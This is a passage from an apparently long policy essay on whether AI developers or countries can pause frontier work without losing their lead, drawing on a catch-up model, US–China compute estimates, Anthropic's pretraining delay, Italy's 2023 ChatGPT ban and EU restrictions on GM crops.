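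The two sets of examples differ in whether one more participant adds to the harm. Voting for the lesser evil does not create another evil party, and an honest user does not make Twitter more harmful, but a second militia does add to the danger of civil war. Which comparison fits AI depends largely on whether another careful developer adds to the risk of catastrophe or mainly replaces a careless one. Pace's examples also raise the separate question of whether a group may impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it.

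An unconditional refusal is easy to believe, because a company that has disbanded its frontier research is not obviously trying to trick its rivals. But the refusal gives rivals no incentive to follow. In the first payoff table, a side that adopts the technology gets 1 in every round if its rival abstains permanently, but soon gets −6 if its rival resumes. A company that leaves for good has to influence its rivals in some other way, such as persuading the public or the government to restrain them.

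Alexander fears that it would have less influence, and that Plan C would suffer if the most worried employees resigned. Mowshowitz answers that the world should both seek a global pause and prepare for failure, but that each person or group need not do both. Some can therefore leave and campaign while others stay. He also argues that people who quit major laboratories and raise the alarm clearly have an effect. In Kydd's terms, a resignation is a costly signal, since someone who gives up a well-paid job over a danger is easier to believe than someone who warns about it and stays. But the company will probably fill the post, perhaps with someone less worried.

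## How long a leader can stop before rivals overtake it

A company or country that pauses on a trial basis risks losing ground to its rivals. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects. By that rule, a country six months ahead can stop for six months.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that a leader could stop for longer than it could if its followers kept up their pace. A follower keeps pace partly by learning from the leader. Once the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn as it gets closer, and it has to close the rest of the gap with its own slower research.

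### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures capability as points on a scale. In the simplest version of the model, each month the follower's own research adds *a* points and diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap *G*. The follower therefore gains *a* + *δG* points per month.

Suppose the leader is 60 points ahead and both sides advance by 10 points a month, which makes the lead six months. Suppose also that 8 of the follower's 10 points come from the leader and 2 from its own research, so that *δ* is 8 ÷ 60, or about 13 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they closely match Gan's main case. If the leader halts, the follower slows down:

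| Months since the halt | Gap left | Monthly gain from the leader | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 8.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 35 | 4.7 | 2 |
| 6 | 19 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.0 | 2 |

The follower needs about twelve months to catch up, compared with six under Amodei's rule. After six months, it still has almost a third of the gap to close.

The general formula comes from following the gap over time. If it is *G*₀ when the leader halts, then after *t* months it is:

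(*G*₀ + *a* ÷ *δ*) × e^(−*δt*) − *a* ÷ *δ*

The follower draws level when this reaches zero, which gives:

catch-up time = (1 ÷ *δ*) × ln(1 + *u*), where *u* = *δG*₀ ÷ *a*

The quantity *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion at the moment of the halt, divided by its progress from its own research. In the example *u* is 8 ÷ 2 = 4, and the catch-up time is 7.5 × ln 5, or 12.1 months. The lead is *G*₀ ÷ (*a* + *δG*₀), the time the follower would need at its old speed. Dividing one by the other leaves only *u*:

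catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

When *u* is close to zero, this ratio is 1, so a follower that learns nothing from the leader catches up in a time equal to the lead. When *u* is 4, the ratio is 2.

The AI Futures Project had proposed that the follower is four to eight months behind and would need about twelve months to catch a halted leader. Gan uses the formula backwards to work out how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion for both figures to hold. The answer is 94 per cent for a four-month lead, 80 per cent for six months and 58 per cent for eight. The twelve months is an assumption, and nobody has measured how much progress comes from diffusion. But the calculation shows that anyone who expects a six-month lead to last a year must also think that followers get about 80 per cent of their progress from leaders.

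In the full model, computing power doubles every six months and better AI speeds up research. The implied share for a six-month lead is then 81 per cent. Gan also keeps the lead at six months and asks what happens if the follower relies less on diffusion and does more research of its own:

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 9.1 |
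| 41% | 7.6 |
| 0% | 6.0 |

A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months without needing to copy it, because the follower now has more computing power than the leader had when making the same progress.

The table compares followers that are equally fast at the start, so it does not show that leaders gain by letting others copy them. If better security halved the rate of diffusion and the follower could not make up the loss, its catch-up time would rise from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter instead, as chip restrictions might, would raise it to 13.5 months.

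The extra time also depends on every developer that the follower learns from stopping at once. If Anthropic paused alone, Chinese companies could keep learning from OpenAI and Google at their old speed, and would reach Anthropic's position in about six months instead of twelve. OpenAI would get there much sooner. A three-month lead lasts about two and a half months under Gan's formula for a follower that has equal computing power and does all its own research. The argument from diffusion therefore supports a pause by a whole country much more than a pause by one company.

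### Slowing down without losing the lead

A leader that slows down instead of halting can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. If the leader's speed is *ν* and the speed of the follower's own research is *a*, the gap moves towards (*ν* − *a*) ÷ *δ*, and the follower overtakes only if that value is negative.

In the example, the leader's lowest safe speed is 2 points a month, a fifth of its normal pace. At 1 point a month, the follower passes it after about sixteen and a half months. Even if the leader stays ahead, slowing down can leave it less time to halt later. At 5 points a month, the gap shrinks and levels off at 22.5 points. If the leader then had to halt completely, the follower would draw level in less than seven months, compared with twelve at the start.

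In the full model, the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the speed the leader could reach with the same capability on the same date. Gan assumes that a developer has to quadruple its research computing power to double its speed, so the leader needs to give only 0.86 per cent of its computing power to capability research to stay in front, compared with the normal 50 per cent. If it gives 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

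### What a pause does to the risk in the model

Gan's model also estimates the chance of catastrophe. It covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. The estimate is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if only the leader pauses for twelve months and works on safety, and 27 per cent if both do.

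These results depend on Gan's inputs. The most important is a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from the leader's own development at full speed, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If that chance is 25 per cent instead, a race between the two countries carries a 28 per cent risk, so any pause can remove much less risk. If the period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best lone pause leaves the risk at 49 per cent.

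The lone pause reduces risk almost as much as the joint one because most of the danger in the model comes from the leader, which accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk when both race. During the pause, the leader moves computing power from capability research to safety research, which makes its later systems less dangerous. If it uses that computing power to serve customers instead and does no safety research, a twelve-month pause leaves the risk at 71 per cent. Someone who thinks researchers can learn little about safety without more advanced AI has no reason to accept the 29 per cent figure.

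Staying just ahead of the follower does not help much either. A leader that gives 0.85 per cent of its computing power to capability research, and only the usual amount to safety, keeps its lead until it finishes. But it develops so slowly that the follower goes through most of the dangerous period alongside it, and the total risk is 72 per cent.

Gan's main results also assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, for instance by intervening against a dangerous system. If the follower's AI remains a threat until the follower has finished too, the risk is 99 per cent when both race and 94 per cent when the leader pauses alone. A lone pause therefore looks good in this model only if the leader restarts in time, wins and can then control what its rival does. A joint pause can last longer, since neither side falls behind. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to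 7 per cent, or to 79 per cent if the follower's AI remains a threat after the leader finishes.

### How far behind the followers are now

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the easiest followers to measure. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds the day when a publicly available closed model first matched each one's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and calculates a gap of 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete.

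These figures depend on the date of measurement. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer released it in November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. The figures also exclude models that companies have built but not released, so the leaders' real advantage is probably larger.

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China are somewhat higher. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models or more than a few months ahead of each other. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. The six months in Gan's main case is therefore reasonable for the two countries, though Kimi's score suggests a shorter lead.

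The difference in computing power is much larger. For Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimate that the site's computing power equals that of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028.

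Wang estimates that the United States as a whole has about seven times China's computing power, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates nine times. The gap in domestic chips is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese companies have made up part of the difference with American chips, some of them smuggled.

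Given these ratios, Gan's twelve months may be too long. In the main case, the follower does its own research as if it had 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. China has between a ninth and a seventh of America's. If speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, China's own research should run at 33 to 38 per cent of American speed instead of 13 per cent. A six-month lead would then last between eight and nine months. This rough calculation assumes that both countries use their chips equally well and that each puts them into a single project, though in practice several companies in each country divide the chips. Parrack considers the possibility of China pooling its computing power when the United States could not, which would shorten the time further.

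### How to tell whether followers depend on leaders

*America First* suggests that if Chinese companies improve mainly by training on the outputs of American models, slowing the American models could slow both countries without a treaty. The essay admits that this is speculation, and notes that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American ones now use. Gan's model doesn't include this flow of ideas from follower to leader. A leader that learns from its rival would lose something by making the rival slow down.

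Amodei accepts part of the reasoning, writing that a company at the front "also accelerates the field". He sees this as a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because being ahead gives the company more influence over how others behave.

According to Raschka, several major open-weight models since 2024 came out two to six months after the closed ones. Followers that depended on leaders would stay this close behind, but so would capable followers with fewer chips, so release dates alone don't show how much followers depend on leaders.

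*America First* proposes measuring what share of each new foreign model's ability comes from public American models. One way would be to train a model twice, once without any output from American models, and compare the results. This would measure how much the developer gained from copying outputs, but not what it learned from published research or from seeing that something was possible.

A larger test may have begun in November, when, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the American government and AI companies moved to block smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the use of American models' outputs for training. In the example with a 60-point gap, a follower that had learned 8 of its 10 points a month from the leader, and lost all 8, would fall from six months behind to almost eleven within half a year. If it had learned only 2 of the 10 from the leader, it would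 fall to just over seven.

The same measures also reduce the chips available for Chinese companies' own research. If those companies fall behind, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was losing American outputs or losing hardware. Comparing companies that had similar chips but relied on American outputs to different degrees would help to separate the two. So would a long period in which American companies released nothing new, because followers that depended on their outputs should slow down as they caught up, while the rest should overtake them without slowing.

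### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the first large stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision.

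Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race, while Lifland estimates that delaying the training run by that long postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both can be right, because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and a run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers have discovered since November.

A rule that temporarily kept new models out of AI research would have a larger effect, because developers use each new model to build the next. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the waiting period started in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive three and a half to five months later.

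Anthropic's delay therefore risks very little of its lead. It could even lengthen the lead over China, because better security makes the weights harder to steal. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were only a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably say so.

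### What a lead is worth

Everything so far assumes that a country loses something important if its rival overtakes it. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Alexander questioned a weaker version of this fear by asking how much of its lead the United States would lose by adopting safety rules.

He estimated that a large company would need about $25 million to test whether a model could hack infrastructure or help to make biological weapons. Training the next major model might cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add about 0.1 per cent. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time and delays would bring the cost of testing closer to 1 per cent. Outside audits and a system for tracking chips might add another 1 per cent. If the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's without the rules, it could train one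 about 9.8 times as large with them.

Alexander thinks that ten times the computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, an extra cost of 2 per cent takes three to six days off that lead. He allows that the true cost might be 10 per cent and that there might be ten such rules, which together would reduce a tenfold advantage to a little under fourfold. That could matter in a close race. But chip exports could shrink the lead more. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and less than twice as much if it sold China advanced chips.

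These figures are a good answer to Johnson's warning about regulation, but a halt would cost far more than 2 per cent.

Bauschard asks what a country is supposed to be leading in, since the United States could have the best model for mathematics while China had AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He argues that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. China would have a serious advantage if it could disable American weapons through cyberattacks that American systems could not detect or stop. A higher score on a general test might not be a serious advantage, particularly if the next American model scored higher still. Drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers, which a better model does not supply by itself.

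Bauschard nevertheless agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts that a lead in models would bring military domination without showing how. Bauschard's argument is strongest against the claim that a few months' lead is decisive. It is weaker if AI can soon design weapons and run factories, because a lead in models could then turn into the other kinds of strength Bauschard lists.

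Parrack expects something like this, but thinks computing power will matter more than the lead in models. More chips speed up research and let a country put more AI workers into its economy and armed forces. Pausing frontier development doesn't change who has the chips, so Parrack thinks the United States can safely slow down. That conclusion depends on export controls continuing to work.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technologies with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity and computers, have shifted power between countries mainly by spreading slowly across many industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding argues that this was because the United States was better at spreading machine tools and standardised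 production, and had trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to do so. Japan overtook the United States in parts of the electronics industry in the 1980s but did not use computers as widely, and it never became the leading economy.

Alexander and Ding disagree about which country has the advantage today in spreading AI through its economy. Alexander thinks China plans to stay a year or two behind in models and win by putting AI into robots, drones and factories sooner. Ding has argued that China is weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. If spread matters most, either country could fall a few months behind at the frontier without losing much power.

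Ding's examples may be a poor guide if leads in AI compound, as Anthropic argues. Electricity took decades to change how factories worked, so a country that adopted it late had time to recover. But if AI spreads as those earlier technologies did, a country would lose far more by banning the use of AI in factories, hospitals and offices than by pausing the development of new models for a year.

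## What people and countries lose when they ban the use of a technology

The losses from a ban on use are easier to measure than those from a research pause, because they immediately affect people who already rely on the technology. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and the European Union has restricted genetically modified crops for more than two decades. In both cases other countries kept the technology, so researchers could compare people under the restrictions with people who kept using it.

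### Italy's month without ChatGPT

In March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see other people's chats and personal information. The Italian data protection authority then ruled that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, and on 31 March OpenAI cut off users in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data for training. The ban came as a surprise, and the authority's reasons were unrelated to ChatGPT's effects on Italian businesses, so economists treat it as a natural experiment. If Italians' work changed during the ban while similar people's work elsewhere did not, the ban is the likely cause.

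Programmers are convenient to study because GitHub, a website where they store and share code, records every change they make. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. On the first two working days of the ban, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to release a finished version of their software, but the difference then disappeared. However, only about 2.4 per cent of these users made a release on a typical day, and broader measures of output showed no clear change.

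The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced this result a year later in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days before the ban and four after it began. They found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced users (those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) were about 10 per cent more likely to do productive work on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced users closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks). Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been slowing the less experienced users down with mistakes they could not spot, and cite a test in which it answered 52 per cent of 517 programming questions incorrectly. They accept that it may simply have been a distraction.

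Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same ban. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Productivity, measured as the total of new projects, changes to code and proposed changes, fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban, and novices benefited most from access. Developers' use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4 per cent. When ChatGPT returned, reviews and discussion of other people's work rose by 9.6 per cent.

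The longer study is the better guide to a month's ban, because a few days are too short to show delays in projects that take weeks. But the loss it found was small. Italian developers averaged about six productive actions a week, so 6.4 per cent comes to roughly one and a half actions each over the whole ban. Counting actions gives a trivial correction the same weight as an important new feature. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, remained available throughout, so both teams measured the loss of one product, not of AI in general.

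### Share prices and forecasts

Investors seemed to expect much larger losses. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, sorted Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or speed up, and matched them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the more exposed Italian companies lost about 9 per cent of their value relative to the less exposed ones. Small and new companies did worst.

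Four weeks without a chatbot can hardly explain a fall of that size. A company worth 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.6 per cent of its value if it made no profit for a month, while 9 per cent of its value equals more than a year's profit. Investors may have feared that Italy would keep restricting AI. That would also explain why, as Bertomeu and colleagues report, the exposed companies did not regain the lost value in the two months after the service returned.

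The 9 per cent figure compares some Italian companies with others, so it doesn't measure what Italy lost as a country. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly. One possible explanation, according to Bertomeu and colleagues, is that the ban protected large listed companies from small rivals that would have used ChatGPT to compete with them. If so, older Italian companies gained part of what new ones lost.

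Financial analysts show more clearly how abstainers compete with adopters, because analysts in several countries publish forecasts about the same Italian companies, and only those working in Italy lost access. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company, and that the ban made forecasts less accurate. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports looked as if AI had helped to write them. Investors could still get forecasts from London or Paris, so some of what the analysts in Italy lost may have gone to their competitors.

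### When people evade a ban

Many Italians looked for ways to keep using ChatGPT. On the first working day of the ban, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by about 52 points on Google's 100-point scale, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky. Over the week, use of a hard-to-block version of Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9 per cent.

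Evasion reduces the harm a ban does because people keep some of the technology's benefits. It also reduces the good the ban does, since Italians who reached ChatGPT through a VPN kept giving OpenAI their data. If the people who evade a ban are typical users, the harm and the good shrink by the same proportion. More often, the people who take the trouble to evade it are those who gain the most from the technology.

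Suppose 100 people use a tool. Twenty of them gain 10 points each, the other eighty gain 1 point each, and all 100 together cause 300 points of harm.

| | Benefit lost | Harm avoided | Net value of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone obeys | 280 | 300 | +20 |
| The 20 keenest evade it, and all users cause equal harm | 80 | 240 | +160 |
| The 20 keenest evade it, and they cause 240 points of the harm | 80 | 60 | −20 |

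If only the people who most want a technology evade a ban, the ban can work better than a strictly enforced one, provided every user does about the same damage. But if those people do most of the damage, as when criminals use a tool for fraud, the ban mainly deprives people who were doing little harm.

People who evade a ban also compete with people in their own country who obey it. Bertomeu and colleagues note that listed companies often restrict VPNs on their networks, while many programmers who contribute to public projects work for themselves or for small firms with fewer rules. Workers who obeyed the Italian ban could fall behind both the French and the Italians who ignored it.

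### What abstainers lose with newer models

The Italian results are for a chatbot from early 2023, and models have since become far better at writing code. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, tested more recent tools in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. At that time, programmers in this position would not have worked more slowly without AI.

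In February 2026 METR reported that programmers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, though the uncertainty range still included no gain. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to submit tasks they might have to do without AI. Their reluctance makes it harder to measure how much programmers lose by working without AI, but it also suggests that they expected to lose a lot.

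A worker who saves time does not necessarily earn more. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers, in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect, to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time on average. Yet two years after ChatGPT appeared, using chatbots had not changed earnings or hours by more than about 1 per cent. So Danes who refused to use chatbots had lost very little pay. They could lose more later if employers begin to promote the fastest workers or dismiss the slowest.

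Abstaining may also preserve skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who had AI help did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked without it. This need not contradict Bonabi and colleagues, who counted the new languages programmers used but did not measure how well they understood them. A company that bans AI for its trainees might get less work from them this year but have better programmers later.

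### Benefits that rivals can take

A hospital that refuses to let AI read its scans may diagnose some patients later than it could have. The delay would hurt its patients but wouldn't benefit a hospital in another country. If the harm from using the technology, such as wrong diagnoses, also stays within the hospital, there is no collective-action problem. The hospital can weigh the benefits against the harm without considering what other hospitals do, and a bad decision hurts only its own staff and patients.

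Some bans benefit the organization that imposes them even if its rivals keep using the technology. In May 2023 Samsung barred employees from using generative AI on company devices after engineers had pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. Protecting its secrets was worth the same to Samsung whether or not other companies did likewise. Kreitmeir and Raschky report that Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, banned AI-written answers because too many were wrong. Its users come for correct answers, so it had reason to ban them even if every other site allowed them.

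Shared harm can still create a prisoner's dilemma when a lone adopter takes nothing from the abstainer. In the report's first example, the two sides were in a prisoner's dilemma when each adopter added a harm between 1 and 5. If a lone adopter took nothing, they would be in one only when that harm was between 1 and 2.

The pressure to adopt is much stronger when people compete for a fixed number of places. Suppose 100 equally good applicants want 10 jobs, and employers are twice as likely to pick an application written with AI. These are their approximate chances:

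| Applicants using AI | Chance for a user | Chance for an abstainer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 50 | 13% | 7% |
| 99 | 10% | 5% |
| All 100 | 10% | – |

Suppose each applicant for a job starts with a 10 per cent chance of getting it. The first to use AI doubles their chance. Once everyone uses it, they all have a 10 per cent chance again, and any money or effort they spent on it was wasted. Yet an applicant who never starts using AI, or who stops, has only a 5 per cent chance if all the others use it.

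Widespread use of a technology may even do harm if the competition it affects was a way of finding the best people. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for short jobs. Before AI could write applications, carefully tailored ones helped clients identify good workers, and clients would pay more for workers who sent them, but they would no longer do so once AI could write them. Galdin and Silbert estimate that if written applications no longer revealed anything about ability, the most able fifth of workers would get 19 per cent fewer jobs and the least able fifth 14 per cent more.

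An employer or university can avoid this by setting the same rule for every applicant, for example by replacing the written application with a supervised test. A profession can do something similar if it bargains with most of the companies that buy its work. Under the contract that ended the Writers Guild of America's strike in 2023, the major American studios may not require writers to use AI, or use AI output to undermine writers' credit. Because the contract binds all of these studios, none can gain an advantage over the others by breaking its terms. Producers who didn't sign it can still compete by using AI-written scripts.

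In most markets, competition also benefits customers. If all translators use AI and charge less, perhaps none of them gains an advantage over the others, but readers get cheaper books. Something similar has happened in farming for decades. A ban would protect translators partly at readers' expense.

### Europe and genetically modified crops

Farmers began growing genetically modified (GM) crops commercially in 1996. Most are modified to resist insects or survive a weedkiller. The United States, Brazil and Argentina took them up quickly. Farmers in the European Union grow almost none, apart from one approved insect-resistant maize grown mainly in Spain. But the EU does allow GM imports for animal feed and food processing, subject to approval and labelling, as Barbosa, Zurita and colleagues (2026) explain in *Public Concerns, Farm-Level Performance, and the GM Crop Debate*.

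*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies of GM soybeans, maize and cotton. On average, farmers who adopted GM crops had 22 per cent higher yields, used 37 per cent less pesticide and made 68 per cent more profit than with conventional crops. Insect-resistant crops raised yields by 25 per cent and weedkiller-tolerant ones by 9 per cent. The altered genes raised yields by protecting plants against damage and did not increase how much a healthy plant could produce.

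A European farmer would probably have gained less than these averages. After allowing for other differences between the studies, Klümper and Qaim found that yields rose 14 percentage points less in developed countries than in developing ones, and profits rose about 60 points less. Many poorer farmers suffer heavy insect damage that they cannot otherwise control, so better seeds save more of their crop.

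National figures have led some people to doubt that Europe lost anything. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Little doubt’ GMOs increase crop yields* (2018), the New York Times reporter Danny Hakim found that American yields had not grown faster than Europe's after two decades of GM farming. The Genetic Literacy Project replied that research shows higher yields, partly because of better pest control. Both findings could be correct. European farmers may have kept up through conventional breeding and other pest control, and GM seeds can lower a farmer's costs even if they don't increase the harvest.

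The benefits also vary by crop and can fade. Barbosa and colleagues cite a study of American counties in which GM varieties raised yields of maize but not soybeans. They also report that some early reductions in pesticide use disappeared as weeds became resistant. Europe's loss therefore depends on which crops its farmers would have planted and how long the benefits would have lasted.

Julian Park and colleagues estimated in 2011 that EU farmers would earn between €443 million and €929 million more a year if they could grow GM maize, soybeans, cotton, rapeseed and sugar beet wherever it was worthwhile. That is a modest sum for the EU as a whole, less than €2 a year for each resident. But it could matter to a maize grower in an area with many pests, who loses far more than most of the people the restrictions are meant to reassure.

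Farmers who don't adopt a technology can also lose income when others use it to produce more, because prices fall for everyone who sells the same crop. *The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies* (Barbosa, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a preliminary model of world farming in which GM crops lower the price of maize by 1.45 per cent and of soybeans by 3.6 per cent. A small fall in price can reduce profit by a larger percentage. Suppose a non-GM maize farm sells its crop for 100 and has costs of 80. A 1.45 per cent fall in price would reduce its profit from 20 to 18.6, or by 7 per cent. A neighbour with the same costs and a 10 per cent larger GM harvest would make a profit of 28.4 at the lower price.

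Even people who adopt a technology can lose once everyone else has adopted it. In the model, people across the world can consume more because of GM crops, but farm wages in Brazil fall by 2.6 per cent. In the 1950s, the American economist Willard Cochrane described this process as a treadmill. The first farmers to use a new technique profit from it, prices fall as others copy them, and the rest then have to adopt it to avoid losing money. Much of the gain goes to people who buy food.

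The EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, much of it GM feed from the Americas. Its livestock farmers therefore get part of the benefit of a technology that the EU mostly refuses to use on its own land. European crop growers lose more, because they compete with these imports but can't grow the same GM crops themselves.

Some of the harm from bans on growing genetically modified (GM) crops may fall outside the countries that impose them. Hansen and Wingender (2023), in *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, estimate that without GM crops the world would have needed 3.4 per cent more cropland to produce as much as it did in 2019. They also estimate that these bans have limited the worldwide gain to a third of what it could have been, and that poor countries would benefit most from lifting theirs.

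### Import rules and gene-edited plants

A country that bans a technology can protect its producers in their home market by also refusing imports made with it, but this does not help them compete abroad. If the EU stopped importing GM maize and soybeans, its own growers would face less competition and could charge more. Its livestock farmers would then pay more for feed, and those who export meat would lose sales to rivals with cheaper feed.

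Governments are more willing to allow imports of GM crops than to let farmers grow them. Barbosa and colleagues count 15 countries that allow farmers to grow GM soybeans and 28 that allow imports. For maize, the figures are 21 and 31.

Refusing to buy products made with a technology can also change what its adopters do. According to Barbosa and colleagues, companies developed a weedkiller-tolerant wheat but never sold it because of concerns about export markets. A farmer who expected foreign buyers to reject GM wheat had little reason to plant it, even where the law allowed it. The same pressure would work on AI products only if buyers could recognise them. A publisher might refuse AI-translated books, but it could not easily tell which translators had used AI and then corrected the result.

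The EU is relaxing its rules for some plants made with certain new genomic techniques, which include precise edits to a plant's own genes. It adopted the new rules on 17 June 2026, and they will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. If a plant has only a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, the EU will treat it like a conventional plant. More heavily altered plants will stay under the strict GM rules, as Europe Sun reports in *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

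Competition from adopters was part of the argument for the change. Jessica Polfjärd, who led the legislation through the European Parliament, said it had "chosen innovation, competitiveness, and food security". Developers outside the EU were already selling, or close to selling, low-gluten wheat and drought-tolerant maize. But the new law keeps the plants at the centre of the original dispute, those that tolerate weedkillers or produce their own insecticide, out of the easier category. Those traits are behind most of the gains that Klümper and Qaim measured.

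The same rules will cover imported plants, so European growers will not have to meet stricter standards than foreign ones selling in the EU. Organic farmers will still not be allowed to use gene-edited plants, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. This may not hurt them, since many of their customers pay more for food grown without such methods. But those customers will keep paying more only if they can trust the label. A laboratory may be unable to tell a small edit from a natural mutation, so organic farmers will depend on seed labels and honest records.

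## What happened when one country gave up a technology first

Europe's restrictions on GM crops did not persuade the United States, Brazil or Argentina to stop planting them. Opponents of a one-sided ban on AI fear a worse response, that rivals will exploit it, while supporters hope rivals will copy it. Past cases offer some support for both views. The United States gave up biological weapons before the Soviet Union agreed to, the Soviet Union once stopped nuclear tests alone, and American companies removed ozone-destroying chemicals from most spray cans while much of the world kept using them. People also cite Japan, which supposedly gave up guns for two centuries.

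### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and began turning its laboratories over to cancer research. It did not expect to lose much, because American officials had concluded that biological weapons had little military use and the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had reason to discourage a weapon that poorer countries could afford.

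A treaty followed quickly. Britain had proposed one in July 1969, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. According to slides from the University of Maryland (2013), based on a history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text between them and removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for verification. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

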